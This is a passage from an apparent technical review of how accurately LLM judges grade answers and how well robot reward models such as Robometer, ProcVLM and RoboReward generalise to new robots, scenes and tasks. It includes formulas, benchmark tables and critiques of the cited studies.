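| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

With the answer key, the 8-billion-parameter model graded better than Opus did without it. The retrieved material hardly helped Opus, because eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of papers. Many of these questions are unusually hard to check, since nobody could verify the answers just by reading them. But Opus also accepted 35.0% of wrong answers to questions about a single paper, where a system may have quoted the efficiency of a comparison cell instead of the best one. Repeating the judgement would have helped little, because Opus gave the same verdict 97.3% of the time when it graded a sample of answers again without the key.

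If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, some of the damage is repairable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into its estimate of a system's accuracy. In the simplest version, if a judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers, a share $t$ of the correct ones and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is

$$\frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

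For Opus without the key, the correction gives $(0.230 - 0.111)/(0.693 - 0.111)$, which recovers the true 20.4%. But the error rates have to be measured on answers from the system being tested. Opus accepted 66.4% of the database system's answers, and correcting that with the same error rates would give an accuracy of 95%, but the true figure was 52.6%. The correction also doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong, so it helps with comparing systems but not with choosing an answer.

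Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer an explanation of why judges depend so much on the key. In their model, a judge without a reference answer in effect solves the question itself and accepts an answer that matches its own. Let $c$ be the chance that the judge's solution is right and $k$ the number of possible answers, and assume that the judge's wrong solutions are spread evenly over the wrong options. The chance that the judge ranks a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

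$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck - 1}{2(k - 1)}$$

With four options, the formula gives a score of 0.73 for a judge that solves 60% of the questions, and 0.5, the same as guessing, for one that solves 25%. Random noise lowers the score, so Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of a set of research mathematics questions with five options, which puts its limit at 0.54, and it scored 0.49 as a judge. On factual questions with open answers, the limit was 0.78 and the score was 0.74. Claude Haiku exceeded its limit on graduate-level science, scoring 0.79 against a limit of 0.69.

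A judge can look discriminating across many questions by giving high marks to every answer to an easy question, since most of those answers are right. Marking this way may explain Haiku's result, but it doesn't help a judge choose among answers to the same question. When Chen and colleagues compared only answers to the same factual question, Sonnet's result fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Tests that pool all questions can therefore make a judge look more useful for best-of-N than it is.

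The model doesn't apply to everything a judge does. A judge can notice mismatched units, or a step that contradicts the one before it, without solving the whole problem. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to questions with one right answer and judges without rubrics or outside evidence. A judge that reads a full chain of thought has more to check than one that sees only a final number, which may be one reason judges did fairly well on ProcessBench without reference answers.

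When a question has a correct answer, giving it to the judge usually makes the grading accurate. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with the correct answers agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of factual questions. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. The experiment created these conflicts artificially by substituting wrong references. The same failure could occur with a correct reference if the judge's knowledge is out of date, as with a recent court ruling or a revised dosage guideline.

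### Agreement with experts

Many answers in law and medicine can't be checked against a computed key, so the natural test of a judge is whether it agrees with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. It compared an LLM judge's assessments with those of the real examining committee and concluded, as its title says, that the LLM was a bad judge. One exam in one legal system can't show how LLM judges perform in law generally, but the committee is the right standard for comparison because its marks decide whether human candidates pass.

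Close agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with an examiner. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial certification exams, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave closely matching scores when they graded with answer keys. This suggests that the choice between them matters little in that setting, but two judges can agree and still differ from an examiner. The same limitation applies to Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings.

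How well a judge appears to match experts also depends on how researchers report agreement. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with expert raters on 84.9% of pairs, but with a $\kappa$ of only 0.51. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) and a one-in-three chance of agreeing, 84.9% would give a $\kappa$ of about 0.77. The percentage leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, and $\kappa$ probably includes them. Judges may be much better at picking a clear winner than at recognising when two answers are equally good.

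Experts also disagree with one another, especially about open-ended work. Developers often validate a judge by reducing several human ratings to one label and counting how often the judge matches it. If three lawyers split two to one on a legal argument, the single label hides the disagreement, and a judge that sides with the third lawyer is marked wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that validating judges this way can lead developers to select one that performs up to 34% worse than a judge chosen by other methods.

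### When judge and generator make the same mistake

A judge is least useful when it has learned the same mistake as the generator. If both models give 1832 as the year Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the judge will accept the wrong date, however carefully it checks the reasoning.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

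The model of the judge as a solver shows what this costs. If $s$ is the chance that the judge's own solution coincides with a given wrong answer, the formula becomes

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}(1 + c - s)$$

For the judge that solves 60% of four-option questions, $s$ is 0.13 and the result is 0.73 if its wrong solutions match the generator's a third of the time. If they match 60% of the time, $s$ is 0.24 and the result falls to 0.68. The real loss may be larger, because questions the generator gets wrong are often hard for the judge too.

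Han and colleagues' results include an extreme case that may have this cause. Qwen3-14B wrote the answers for all six systems, one of which had to answer from memory. That system was right 4.2% of the time, but both Qwen judges ranked it best of the six when they didn't have the answer key. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. The judges may have accepted invented figures because they would have produced similar ones themselves.

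Adding more judges is an obvious remedy, but it works only if their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they provide as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56 on 400 pairs of responses, so the three count as 1.4 judges. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\rho$. Even a hundred judges with the same correlation would count as fewer than 1.8.

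Some of that correlation may come from wrong reference labels, since every judge that answers correctly on a mislabeled pair appears to make the same error. Suppose three judges each disagree with 8% of the labels, and the label is wrong in a quarter of those disagreements, or 2% of all pairs. Even if the judges' real errors were independent, the measured correlation would be about 0.23. That is well below 0.56, so the judges probably do share many real errors, but the effective number of judges could be somewhat higher than 1.4.

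Mixing strong and weak judges gives more independent information. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, because the small judges' independence didn't make up for their lower accuracy. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

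Checking a small sample of a panel's judgments against trusted labels reveals errors that the judges share, but experts are still needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This is usually the case for a newly released model that may be better than any available judge.

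### What a trained reward model would avoid

Only discriminative reward models fully avoid position bias and variation between runs. Generative reward models often sample several checks, so their scores can vary between runs. Evaluators trained to compare pairs, such as Singh and colleagues', can still depend on the order of the responses. Developers can also adjust a trained model's scale with labelled examples, and it stays fixed until the next training run, whereas a provider may change a commercial judge without notice.

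Trained reward models share most of the other errors. Step length influenced VersaPRM's scores, and Tiwari and colleagues' PRM rewarded particular phrasings. No reward model sees a reference answer when it scores a new question, although training on labels made with reference answers may teach it some of the missing knowledge. Training can also pass errors on. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that evaluators trained on human ratings inherit the raters' biases. Similarly, a PRM trained on a judge's labels can learn the judge's misconceptions. A developer who uses that judge to check the PRM might then be reassured when the two agree on steps that both get wrong.

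Stronger judges make fewer errors that come from missing knowledge or weak reasoning. On JudgeBench, $\kappa$ rose from 0.31 with GPT-4o to 0.49 with GPT-4.1 and 0.61 with GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88, all with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. Position bias is very small in some of the best judges, but it hasn't declined steadily, and GPT-5.4 had more of it than GPT-4o. Shared errors may become a bigger problem, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grow more alike as they become more capable. A better judge will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be ones that a strong generator also makes.

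## Whether robot reward models carry over to new robots, scenes and tasks

Some robot reward models predict success from video and a written instruction, much as an ORM scores a written solution. Others estimate progress, usually as a number from 0 to 1 for each frame, which gives a robot in training useful rewards before it has ever finished the task.

### Why successful demonstrations teach elapsed time

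Progress labels mostly come from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Labelling every frame by hand would be slow, so developers often give frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames the label

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

If every demonstration succeeds, a model can fit these labels without looking at the object. When a robot puts a carrot in a bowl, for example, the arm leaves its resting position early, closes its gripper about halfway through and withdraws at the end, so its pose alone shows roughly how much time has passed. If the gripper misses the carrot on a later attempt but the arm makes the same movements, the score still climbs towards 1.

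The labels also misrepresent robots that get stuck. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProcVLM* that a robot may spend many steps retrying a grasp, so time passes but the task doesn't advance.

### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers often test progress estimates with value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between a model's scores and time during a successful attempt. It's 1 if the scores rise in step with time and −1 if they fall. A model that has learned only elapsed time would get a perfect VOC, so the measure can't detect this failure.

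Kendall's tau compares different attempts at the same task. For $n$ attempts of different quality, let $C$ be the number of pairs that the final scores put in the right order and $D$ the number they put in the wrong order. Then

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tied pairs count towards neither $C$ nor $D$. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau_a)/2$, so a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order.

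In this invented example, a model scores three attempts at the carrot task:

| What happens | Scores over time |
|---|---|
| The carrot ends up in the bowl | 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 |
| The carrot lands beside the bowl | 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 |
| The gripper never picks up the carrot | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.85 |

The successful attempt has a VOC of 0.99, but both unsuccessful attempts have higher final scores, so a robot trained on these scores would learn to drop the carrot beside the bowl. Only one of the three pairs, the two unsuccessful attempts, is in the right order, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

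### Learning from comparisons and failures

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *ROBOMETER* by also training on comparisons between attempts. For these comparisons, a failed attempt only needs to be ranked below a successful one, so nobody has to decide whether it completed 40% or 60% of the task.

Their model, Robometer, started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. During training, it watched two videos and predicted which one better followed the instruction. It also predicted progress and success for each frame of the first video, though the failed attempts mostly had no progress labels. The training pairs came from three sources:

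- two attempts at the same task, one better than the other
- two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them
- a successful video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work

The training set has over a million trajectories from 21 robot embodiments, plus videos of people. Each trajectory is a video paired with an instruction, so the same recording can count several times. For example, Liang and colleagues got 216,911 trajectories from 34,098 long recordings from one robot by including the separate steps. About 140,000 trajectories come from collections that include failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated.

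For testing, Liang and colleagues recorded new attempts at three institutions, with six embodiments including human hands. Three of the robots were absent from the training set. (The text gives 976 test trajectories, but a table of the robot recordings adds up to 571.) They calculated VOC with the Pearson correlation, which is highest when scores rise in a straight line. Here are the results for some of the trained models:

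| Reward model | Training trajectories | VOC | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 45,000 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward-8B | 45,000 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 45,000 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robo-Dopamine-8B | 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 1 million | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robometer | 1 million | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there were no ties, a tau of 0.64 would mean that Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly. (The text gives its tau as 0.66.) RoboReward probably produced many ties because it gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5. Robo-Dopamine was run without the image of the finished task that it was designed to use, so the comparison may underrate it.

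The table also helps explain Robometer's lead. With the same data and a base model of the same size, its training method raised tau by 0.05 over RoboReward-4B, and the larger dataset added another 0.09. ReWiND, a small network without a pretrained vision-language model, could hardly rank attempts even with a large dataset.

Liang and colleagues then removed parts of Robometer's training:

| Training | VOC | Tau | Average final score, success minus failure |
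|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress, comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The model trained only on progress has almost the same VOC as the full model but less than half its tau. Its final scores for successes and failures differ by only 0.08, as expected of a model that mostly tracks time. Its VOC is lower when averaged across robots, at 0.81, because it reached only 0.20 on a pair of Trossen arms. Training on comparisons helps even without real failures, perhaps because the reversed videos show what losing progress looks like. Removing the reversed videos from the full training lowered tau to 0.48, a larger drop than from removing either of the other kinds of comparison.

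Showing the model both videos together during training also mattered. When Liang and colleagues instead scored each video separately and trained on the difference between the scores, the usual method for chatbot reward models, tau fell to 0.33. This is surprising because tau is calculated from progress scores for one video at a time. Showing the videos together during training evidently changed how the model scored single videos.

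### Familiar and unfamiliar robots

The results for each group of recordings show how much an unfamiliar robot body matters. The three new robots are presumably the SO-101, Trossen and Koch arms. Liang and colleagues say the first two were absent from training, and their list of training data includes no Koch arms.

| Robot and institution | In the training data? | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Franka, University of Southern California | Yes | 0.63 |
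| Franka, MIT | Yes | 0.57 |
| xArm, University of Southern California | Yes | 0.75 |
| Koch, two arms, University of Southern California | No | 0.48 |
| Trossen, two arms, University of Southern California | No | 0.57 |
| SO-101, University of Texas at Dallas | No | 0.87 |

The average tau is 0.65 for familiar robots and 0.64 for unfamiliar ones. Both the best and the worst results come from unfamiliar robots, so something else must account for most of the variation, and task difficulty is a likely cause. The SO-101 mostly moved household objects, such as bread into an oven, whereas the Trossen arms had to unzip a pencil case and stir a pot. Some robots have only a few dozen recordings, so these figures can't rule out a modest drop in tau on unfamiliar robots, but there is no sign of a large one.

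Liang and colleagues also used Robometer's scores in reinforcement learning to steer π0, a general-purpose robot policy, without changing π0 itself. A Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a table. Training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, Robometer raised the rate from 20% to 70% and RoboReward left it at 20%. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the two models differ by six successes on the bowl task, which could be chance, and by ten on the corn task. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

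The Franka test used a familiar robot in an unfamiliar scene. Liang and colleagues also tested Robometer on the SO-101, a robot it wasn't trained on. They trained policies on a mixture of expert and clumsy demonstrations, and using Robometer's scores gave an average success rate 2.4 times that of the best alternative on each of two tasks. Robometer's scores can therefore be useful on a new robot, at least for simple manipulation with a single arm.

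### Progress measured by steps of the task

Feng and colleagues took another route away from elapsed time. They had a large vision-language model divide about 400,000 recordings into subtasks, such as grasping and placing, and gave each subtask a share of the total progress. For a task with $K$ subtasks and total duration $T$, a subtask that lasts $d_k$ gets the weight

$$w_k = \text{clip}\left(\frac{K d_k}{T},\ 0.75,\ 1.25\right)$$

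where clip raises values below 0.75 to 0.75 and lowers values above 1.25 to 1.25. Each subtask's share is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Suppose a robot spends two seconds reaching, two grasping and eight carrying. Labels based on time would give carrying 67% of the progress, but here the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, so carrying gets 45%. Within a subtask, progress rises with the amount of visible change, so a robot that sits still gains almost nothing.

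The resulting model, ProcVLM, has 2 billion parameters and infers the remaining steps before estimating progress. Feng and colleagues compared it with Robometer and a 4-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine on simulated tasks absent from ProcVLM's training. Without demonstrations of the new tasks, ProcVLM had a VOC of 0.73, compared with 0.72 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.53 for Robometer.

The test format probably put Robometer at a disadvantage. Feng and colleagues showed the models short runs of frames separately and in shuffled order, whereas Robometer is trained to work from the video so far, including its first frame. They also had to give Robo-Dopamine a blank image in place of an earlier view, which they acknowledge may have hurt its performance.

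On recordings of real robots from RoboFAC, a collection focused on failures, the ranking of the models depended on the measure. Robo-Dopamine-8B had the highest VOC at 0.91, compared with 0.49 for ProcVLM and 0.41 for Robometer. But ProcVLM was best at detecting success, with a Matthews correlation coefficient (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) of 0.67, compared with 0.55 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.45 for Robometer. After training on one successful demonstration per task, ProcVLM rose to 0.91 on VOC and 0.79 on detecting success, while Robometer barely changed.

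### Changing the robot and the scene separately

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that changes the robot and the environment one at a time. It covers 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, all for two-armed robots, and has 2,792 test trajectories. In simulation, the standard robot is a pair of ARX arms and the new one is a pair of UR5e arms. In the real world, the standard robot is an AgiBot Genie02 and the new one is the ARX pair. New environments differ in lighting, clutter and scene appearance.

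Success accuracy is the share of pairs in which a successful attempt gets a higher final score than an unsuccessful one. Ties count as errors. Liu and colleagues calculate VOC from ranks, so scores that keep rising but at an uneven rate don't lower it.

They also calculate it for longer tasks in which the scene looks similar again after more work has been done, and call this Memory-VOC. For example, if a robot puts two apples into a lidded box, the closed box looks the same after each apple, and only the earlier video shows how far the task has progressed.

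Each cell in the table gives the results for the standard setting, the new robot and the new environment, in that order. The last two models each had one demonstration per task, recorded with the standard robot in the standard environment.

| Reward model | Success accuracy (%) | VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 81.3 / 85.4 / 79.1 | 0.86 / 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.02 / −0.08 / −0.06 |
| RynnValue-4B | 82.1 / 79.7 / 76.5 | 0.73 / 0.78 / 0.67 | −0.24 / −0.23 / −0.17 |
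| Flora | 90.0 / 91.5 / 89.9 | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.82 / 0.94 |
| RoboReward-8B | 31.3 / 32.1 / 26.8 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.81 |
| ProcVLM, one demonstration | 83.0 / 84.0 / 72.5 | 0.91 / 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.24 / 0.15 / 0.21 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B, one demonstration | 86.4 / 87.0 / 79.9 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.19 / −0.04 / 0.13 |

Recognising success carried over well to the new robot. Liu and colleagues tested 18 models specially trained to assess robots, counting different sizes and versions separately and including those given one demonstration. Thirteen of them judged success more accurately on the new robot. An unfamiliar body can't make the task easier, so the new robot's failures were probably more obvious, and the small differences in the table mean little.

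The models were less reliable at tracking accumulated progress. Memory-VOC fell on the new robot for 12 of the 18 models, including Flora, which grades how much of a task is complete and was otherwise the strongest. Two general-purpose models that recognised success well, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, also lost about 12 points each. But most of the specially trained models already had a low Memory-VOC with the standard robot.

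A model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect Memory-VOC too, so a high score doesn't prove that a model remembers earlier steps. To test for this, Liu and colleagues played successful videos forwards and then backwards, and checked whether the scores rose and then fell. A model that only tracked time would get 0, because its perfect score for the forward half would cancel its opposite score for the reversed half. RoboReward-8B scored 0.43, which suggests that elapsed time accounts for some of its good result on the longer tasks. Robometer scored 0.89, so it does respond when the robot undoes its work, but its scores seem to depend mostly on how the scene looks now. Flora did well on both tests, with 0.83 on the reversed videos.

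RoboValue's results also reverse Feng and colleagues' ranking. Without a demonstration, ProcVLM had a VOC of 0.51 in the standard setting, compared with 0.86 for Robometer, and ProcVLM's success accuracy was 62.2%. RoboValue is probably the fairer comparison because it gives models their usual kind of input where possible. In both comparisons, ProcVLM improves greatly with one demonstration.

### Does the scene matter more than the robot?

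The new environment lowered success accuracy for all seven models that had a demonstration, by an average of 7.5 points. The new robot raised their average accuracy by 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of these models' judgements still depend on what the demonstration looked like.

That would make the scene more important than the robot, but the new scenes may simply be harder. Clutter can hide an object from any model, with or without a demonstration. Three of the seven models can be compared with versions that had no demonstration, which shows how much of the benefit carries over. The table gives the gain in success accuracy, in percentage points, from having one demonstration:

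| Reward model | Standard setting | New robot | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcVLM-2B | 20.8 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| VLAC-2B | 30.8 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| VLAC-8B | 22.6 | 17.2 | 20.2 |

The demonstration's benefit shrank by similar amounts with the new robot and in the new environment, if anything slightly more with the new robot. Between 65% and 90% of the benefit remained in every case. The demonstration therefore still helped ProcVLM in the new environment, although its accuracy with one fell from 83.0% to 72.5%. Its accuracy without a demonstration also fell there, by 6.5 points. The same check isn't possible for Robo-Dopamine, whose older versions lost the most accuracy in new environments apart from ProcVLM, because it has no results without a demonstration.

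For the models without demonstrations, the "standard" robot is only the benchmark's usual robot and may not be in their training data. Their accuracy is similar across several robots, but this doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose outside their training domain.

### New tasks and the wrong object

A new task also changes the instruction. Robometer usually distinguishes a video of the instructed task from a video of a very different one. In Liang and colleagues' tests with new scenes and robots, it picked the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time.

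Liu and colleagues made this harder by changing a detail of the instruction, such as the object, action, placement or a constraint. A model passed only if its score rose more with the true instruction than with any of the four altered versions, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. Robometer passed 29.3% of the time in the standard setting, 28.6% with the new robot and 20.3% in the new environment. Objects were its main weakness. In the standard setting, it preferred the right object to the wrong one in only 54% of cases, but the right action in 85%.

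Flora passed about 69% of the time in all three settings. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its training on partly completed tasks and explicit criteria for each step. Robo-Dopamine passed less than 6% of the time in every setting and usually gave the same score whichever instruction it received. It seems to compare the video with the demonstration and make little use of the instruction. That may be good enough for one fixed task, but a robot asked to pick up the red cup could get a full score for picking up the blue one.

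### Errors and recoveries

The hardest judgements in RoboValue concern what happens after a robot makes an error. Liu and colleagues recorded robots making an error and then ignoring it, correcting it, or trying and failing to correct it. The score should fall during the error, rise during a correction attempt, and then keep rising if the attempt works or fall again if it doesn't. If the robot ignores the error, the score shouldn't rise before the end of the affected subtask. A model gets credit for a recording only if its scores move in the right direction at every stage.

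A model whose output moved up or down at random would pass 25% of recordings with an ignored error, which require two correct movements, and 12.5% of the others, which require three, for an average of 16.7%. Robometer averaged 24.8%, Flora 26.5% and Robo-Dopamine 2.0-8B, the best of the specially trained models, 38.8%.

Liang and colleagues show an example in which Robometer's score drops sharply when a robot lets go of a marker. In RoboValue, Robometer's score fell during the initial error only 49% to 57% of the time, depending on what happened afterwards, and it fell 45% of the time when a recovery attempt failed. Robo-Dopamine's score fell during about 70% of initial errors, but after only 49% of failed recoveries. Many models seem to reward attempts to correct an error whether or not the attempts succeed.

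Models were also poor at finding when an error began. Liu and colleagues took the start of the largest fall in score as the model's estimate and measured how far it was from the true time, as a share of the recording's length. Robometer was off by an average of 29.8% with the standard robot and 35.1% with the new one, or about six and seven seconds in a 20-second recording. If errors were equally likely to begin at any point, always guessing the middle would be off by 25% on average. Flora was off by close to 25% in all three settings.

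Liu and colleagues report recovery results only for the standard setting, so it's unknown whether a new robot makes them worse. Even in the standard setting, the results are too low for a developer to rely on these models when training a robot to correct its mistakes.

### Body, camera or kind of failure

Including failed attempts in the training data probably matters more than including the same robot. In a simulation with one kind of robot arm, Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on 1,709 successful demonstrations and tested it on unfamiliar tasks. Adding 1,929 failed attempts raised tau from 0.74 to 0.92. In their real recordings, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar robots was only 0.01. The failed attempts also more than doubled the training data, but they were especially relevant to the test because Liang and colleagues created the training and test failures in the same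 way, by adding random noise to the robot's movements.

Robometer did worse on failures from another source, RoboFAC, where its tau was 0.44 without further training and 0.80 after training on that collection. RoboFAC also has its own scenes and tasks, so the failures may not account for the whole difference. Liang and colleagues expect Robometer to miss rare failures that don't resemble its training data. They also expect it to miss failures that depend on touch, such as a weakening grip, until they become visible.

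None of these studies isolates the effect of the camera. In RoboValue, each robot has its own head and wrist cameras, so the camera changes along with the body. Changing both hardly affected the recognition of success, which suggests that an ordinary change of camera does little harm. The effect could still be much worse if the gripper blocks the camera's view.

Researchers could measure the camera's effect by filming the same attempts from several positions at once and comparing the scores. The effect of the robot's body is harder to isolate because two robots never fail in exactly the same way, but researchers could stage the same failures on both, such as dropping the object at the same point. Until someone runs these experiments, a developer with a new two-armed robot can reasonably expect a good reward model to tell finished tasks from unfinished ones about as well as before. Before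 using the scores for training, the developer should record some of the new robot's failures and check that they score lower than its successes.

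## Trained robot reward models against general vision-language models

Instead of using a trained reward model, a developer can ask a general-purpose vision-language model how well the robot did. Such a model was probably trained on images of more kinds of kitchens and tools than any robot dataset contains. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared 20 existing models with two they had trained to score robots. One of the trained models narrowly came first.

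### Turning successes into failures

Public robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues used two methods to create failure examples from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories.

One method was to change the instruction. Suppose a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on a stove. If the instruction is to clean the pot, the same video shows a complete failure. If it's to put the pepper on a shelf, the robot has partly succeeded, because it did pick up the pepper. The other method was to keep the instruction and cut the video off before the robot finishes.

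Each attempt is scored from 1 to 5. It gets 1 if nothing relevant has changed by the end, 3 if there is good progress but a major requirement is unmet, 4 if one minor requirement is missing and 5 if everything is done. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the altered instructions, which a small Qwen model then wrote. GPT-5 mini then rejected any scores that didn't fit the video.

Lee and colleagues added episodes from RoboArena, where robots fail on their own and people score the results. This gave them 45,072 training examples, which they used to fine-tune Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their test, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 14 embodiments, including 1,000 from RoboArena. A person checked every test example and discarded those with an unjustified score.

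### The ranking

The benchmark measures mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the model's score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|$$

If a model gives 5 to three attempts that deserve 5, 4 and 2, its error is (0 + 1 + 3)/3, or 1.33. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Here are some of the results:

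| Model | Rank | Error, all datasets | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untrained | 16 | 1.032 | 0.929 |

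Training lowered the error of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 0.227 and of the smaller one by 0.187. Google also trained Gemini Robotics-ER on robot data, but that model did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B did before training, so robot data alone doesn't explain the advantage.

RoboReward 8B's overall error is only 0.026 lower than GPT-5 mini's, and GPT-5 mini was more accurate on 12 of the 23 datasets. The overall error gives each dataset the same weight, whether it has 19 videos or 1,000. If every video counted equally, the error would be about 0.70 for RoboReward 8B and 0.76 for GPT-5 mini, a wider gap that comes mostly from RoboArena.

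Accuracy varied far more between datasets than between the leading models. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on a set of household tasks with a Franka arm and 1.366 on a pair of xArms handling towels. RoboReward 8B's error ranged from 0.100 on one pick-and-place dataset to 1.394 on the same pair of xArms. The paper's text attributes GPT-5's 1.366 to a PR2 robot, but its full table lists it under the xArms.

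Training improved the 8-billion-parameter model on 19 datasets but made it worse on three. Its error rose from 1.085 to 1.394 on the xArms and from 0.700 to 1.200 on the Franka household tasks. Each of these datasets supplied fewer than 170 training examples, but that can't be the whole reason, because the model improved most on a dataset that supplied only 97.

### What the test favours

The test measures how well RoboReward handles new instructions in familiar surroundings. Lee and colleagues kept task descriptions from appearing in both training and test, but all 23 test datasets also supplied training examples. RoboReward had therefore been trained on the same robots, and often the same rooms and camera angles. The general models may have been trained on some of these public videos, but probably without scores attached. On robots absent from its training data, RoboReward performed worse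 than Robometer.

GPT-5 mini had an advantage of its own because it helped create and filter the artificial failures, so the test has few artificial examples that it would have scored differently. The people who checked the examples also saw its explanations for accepting the scores, which may have influenced them. Both effects could help explain why GPT-5 mini beat the larger GPT-5. But it also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people supplied the scores, so the larger model may be worse at scoring robot videos.

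RoboArena is the better test of natural failures, the mistakes robots make on their own. GPT-5 mini did slightly worse there than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B, and training lowered Qwen's error by only 0.079, about a third of the overall improvement. RoboReward still came first, but training seems to help much less on these failures.

An experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model points the same way. Lee and colleagues retrained it without some or all of the artificial failures:

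| Training data | Error, all datasets | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

When trained without artificial failures, the model did much worse than the untrained one. This is probably because every remaining Open X-Embodiment example had a score of 5, so the model could learn to give a 5 to any video that resembled them. Lee and colleagues conclude that natural failures from a single robot platform aren't enough and that a general reward model needs varied failures from many scenes.

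That conclusion is reasonable, but the same procedure generated the artificial failures in both the training and test sets. Some of the improvement from 1.450 to 0.845 may come from learning what these artificial failures look like. Adding them to the training data made no noticeable difference on RoboArena's natural failures. A fairer test would use natural failures from several robots that RoboReward wasn't trained on.

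### Training a real robot

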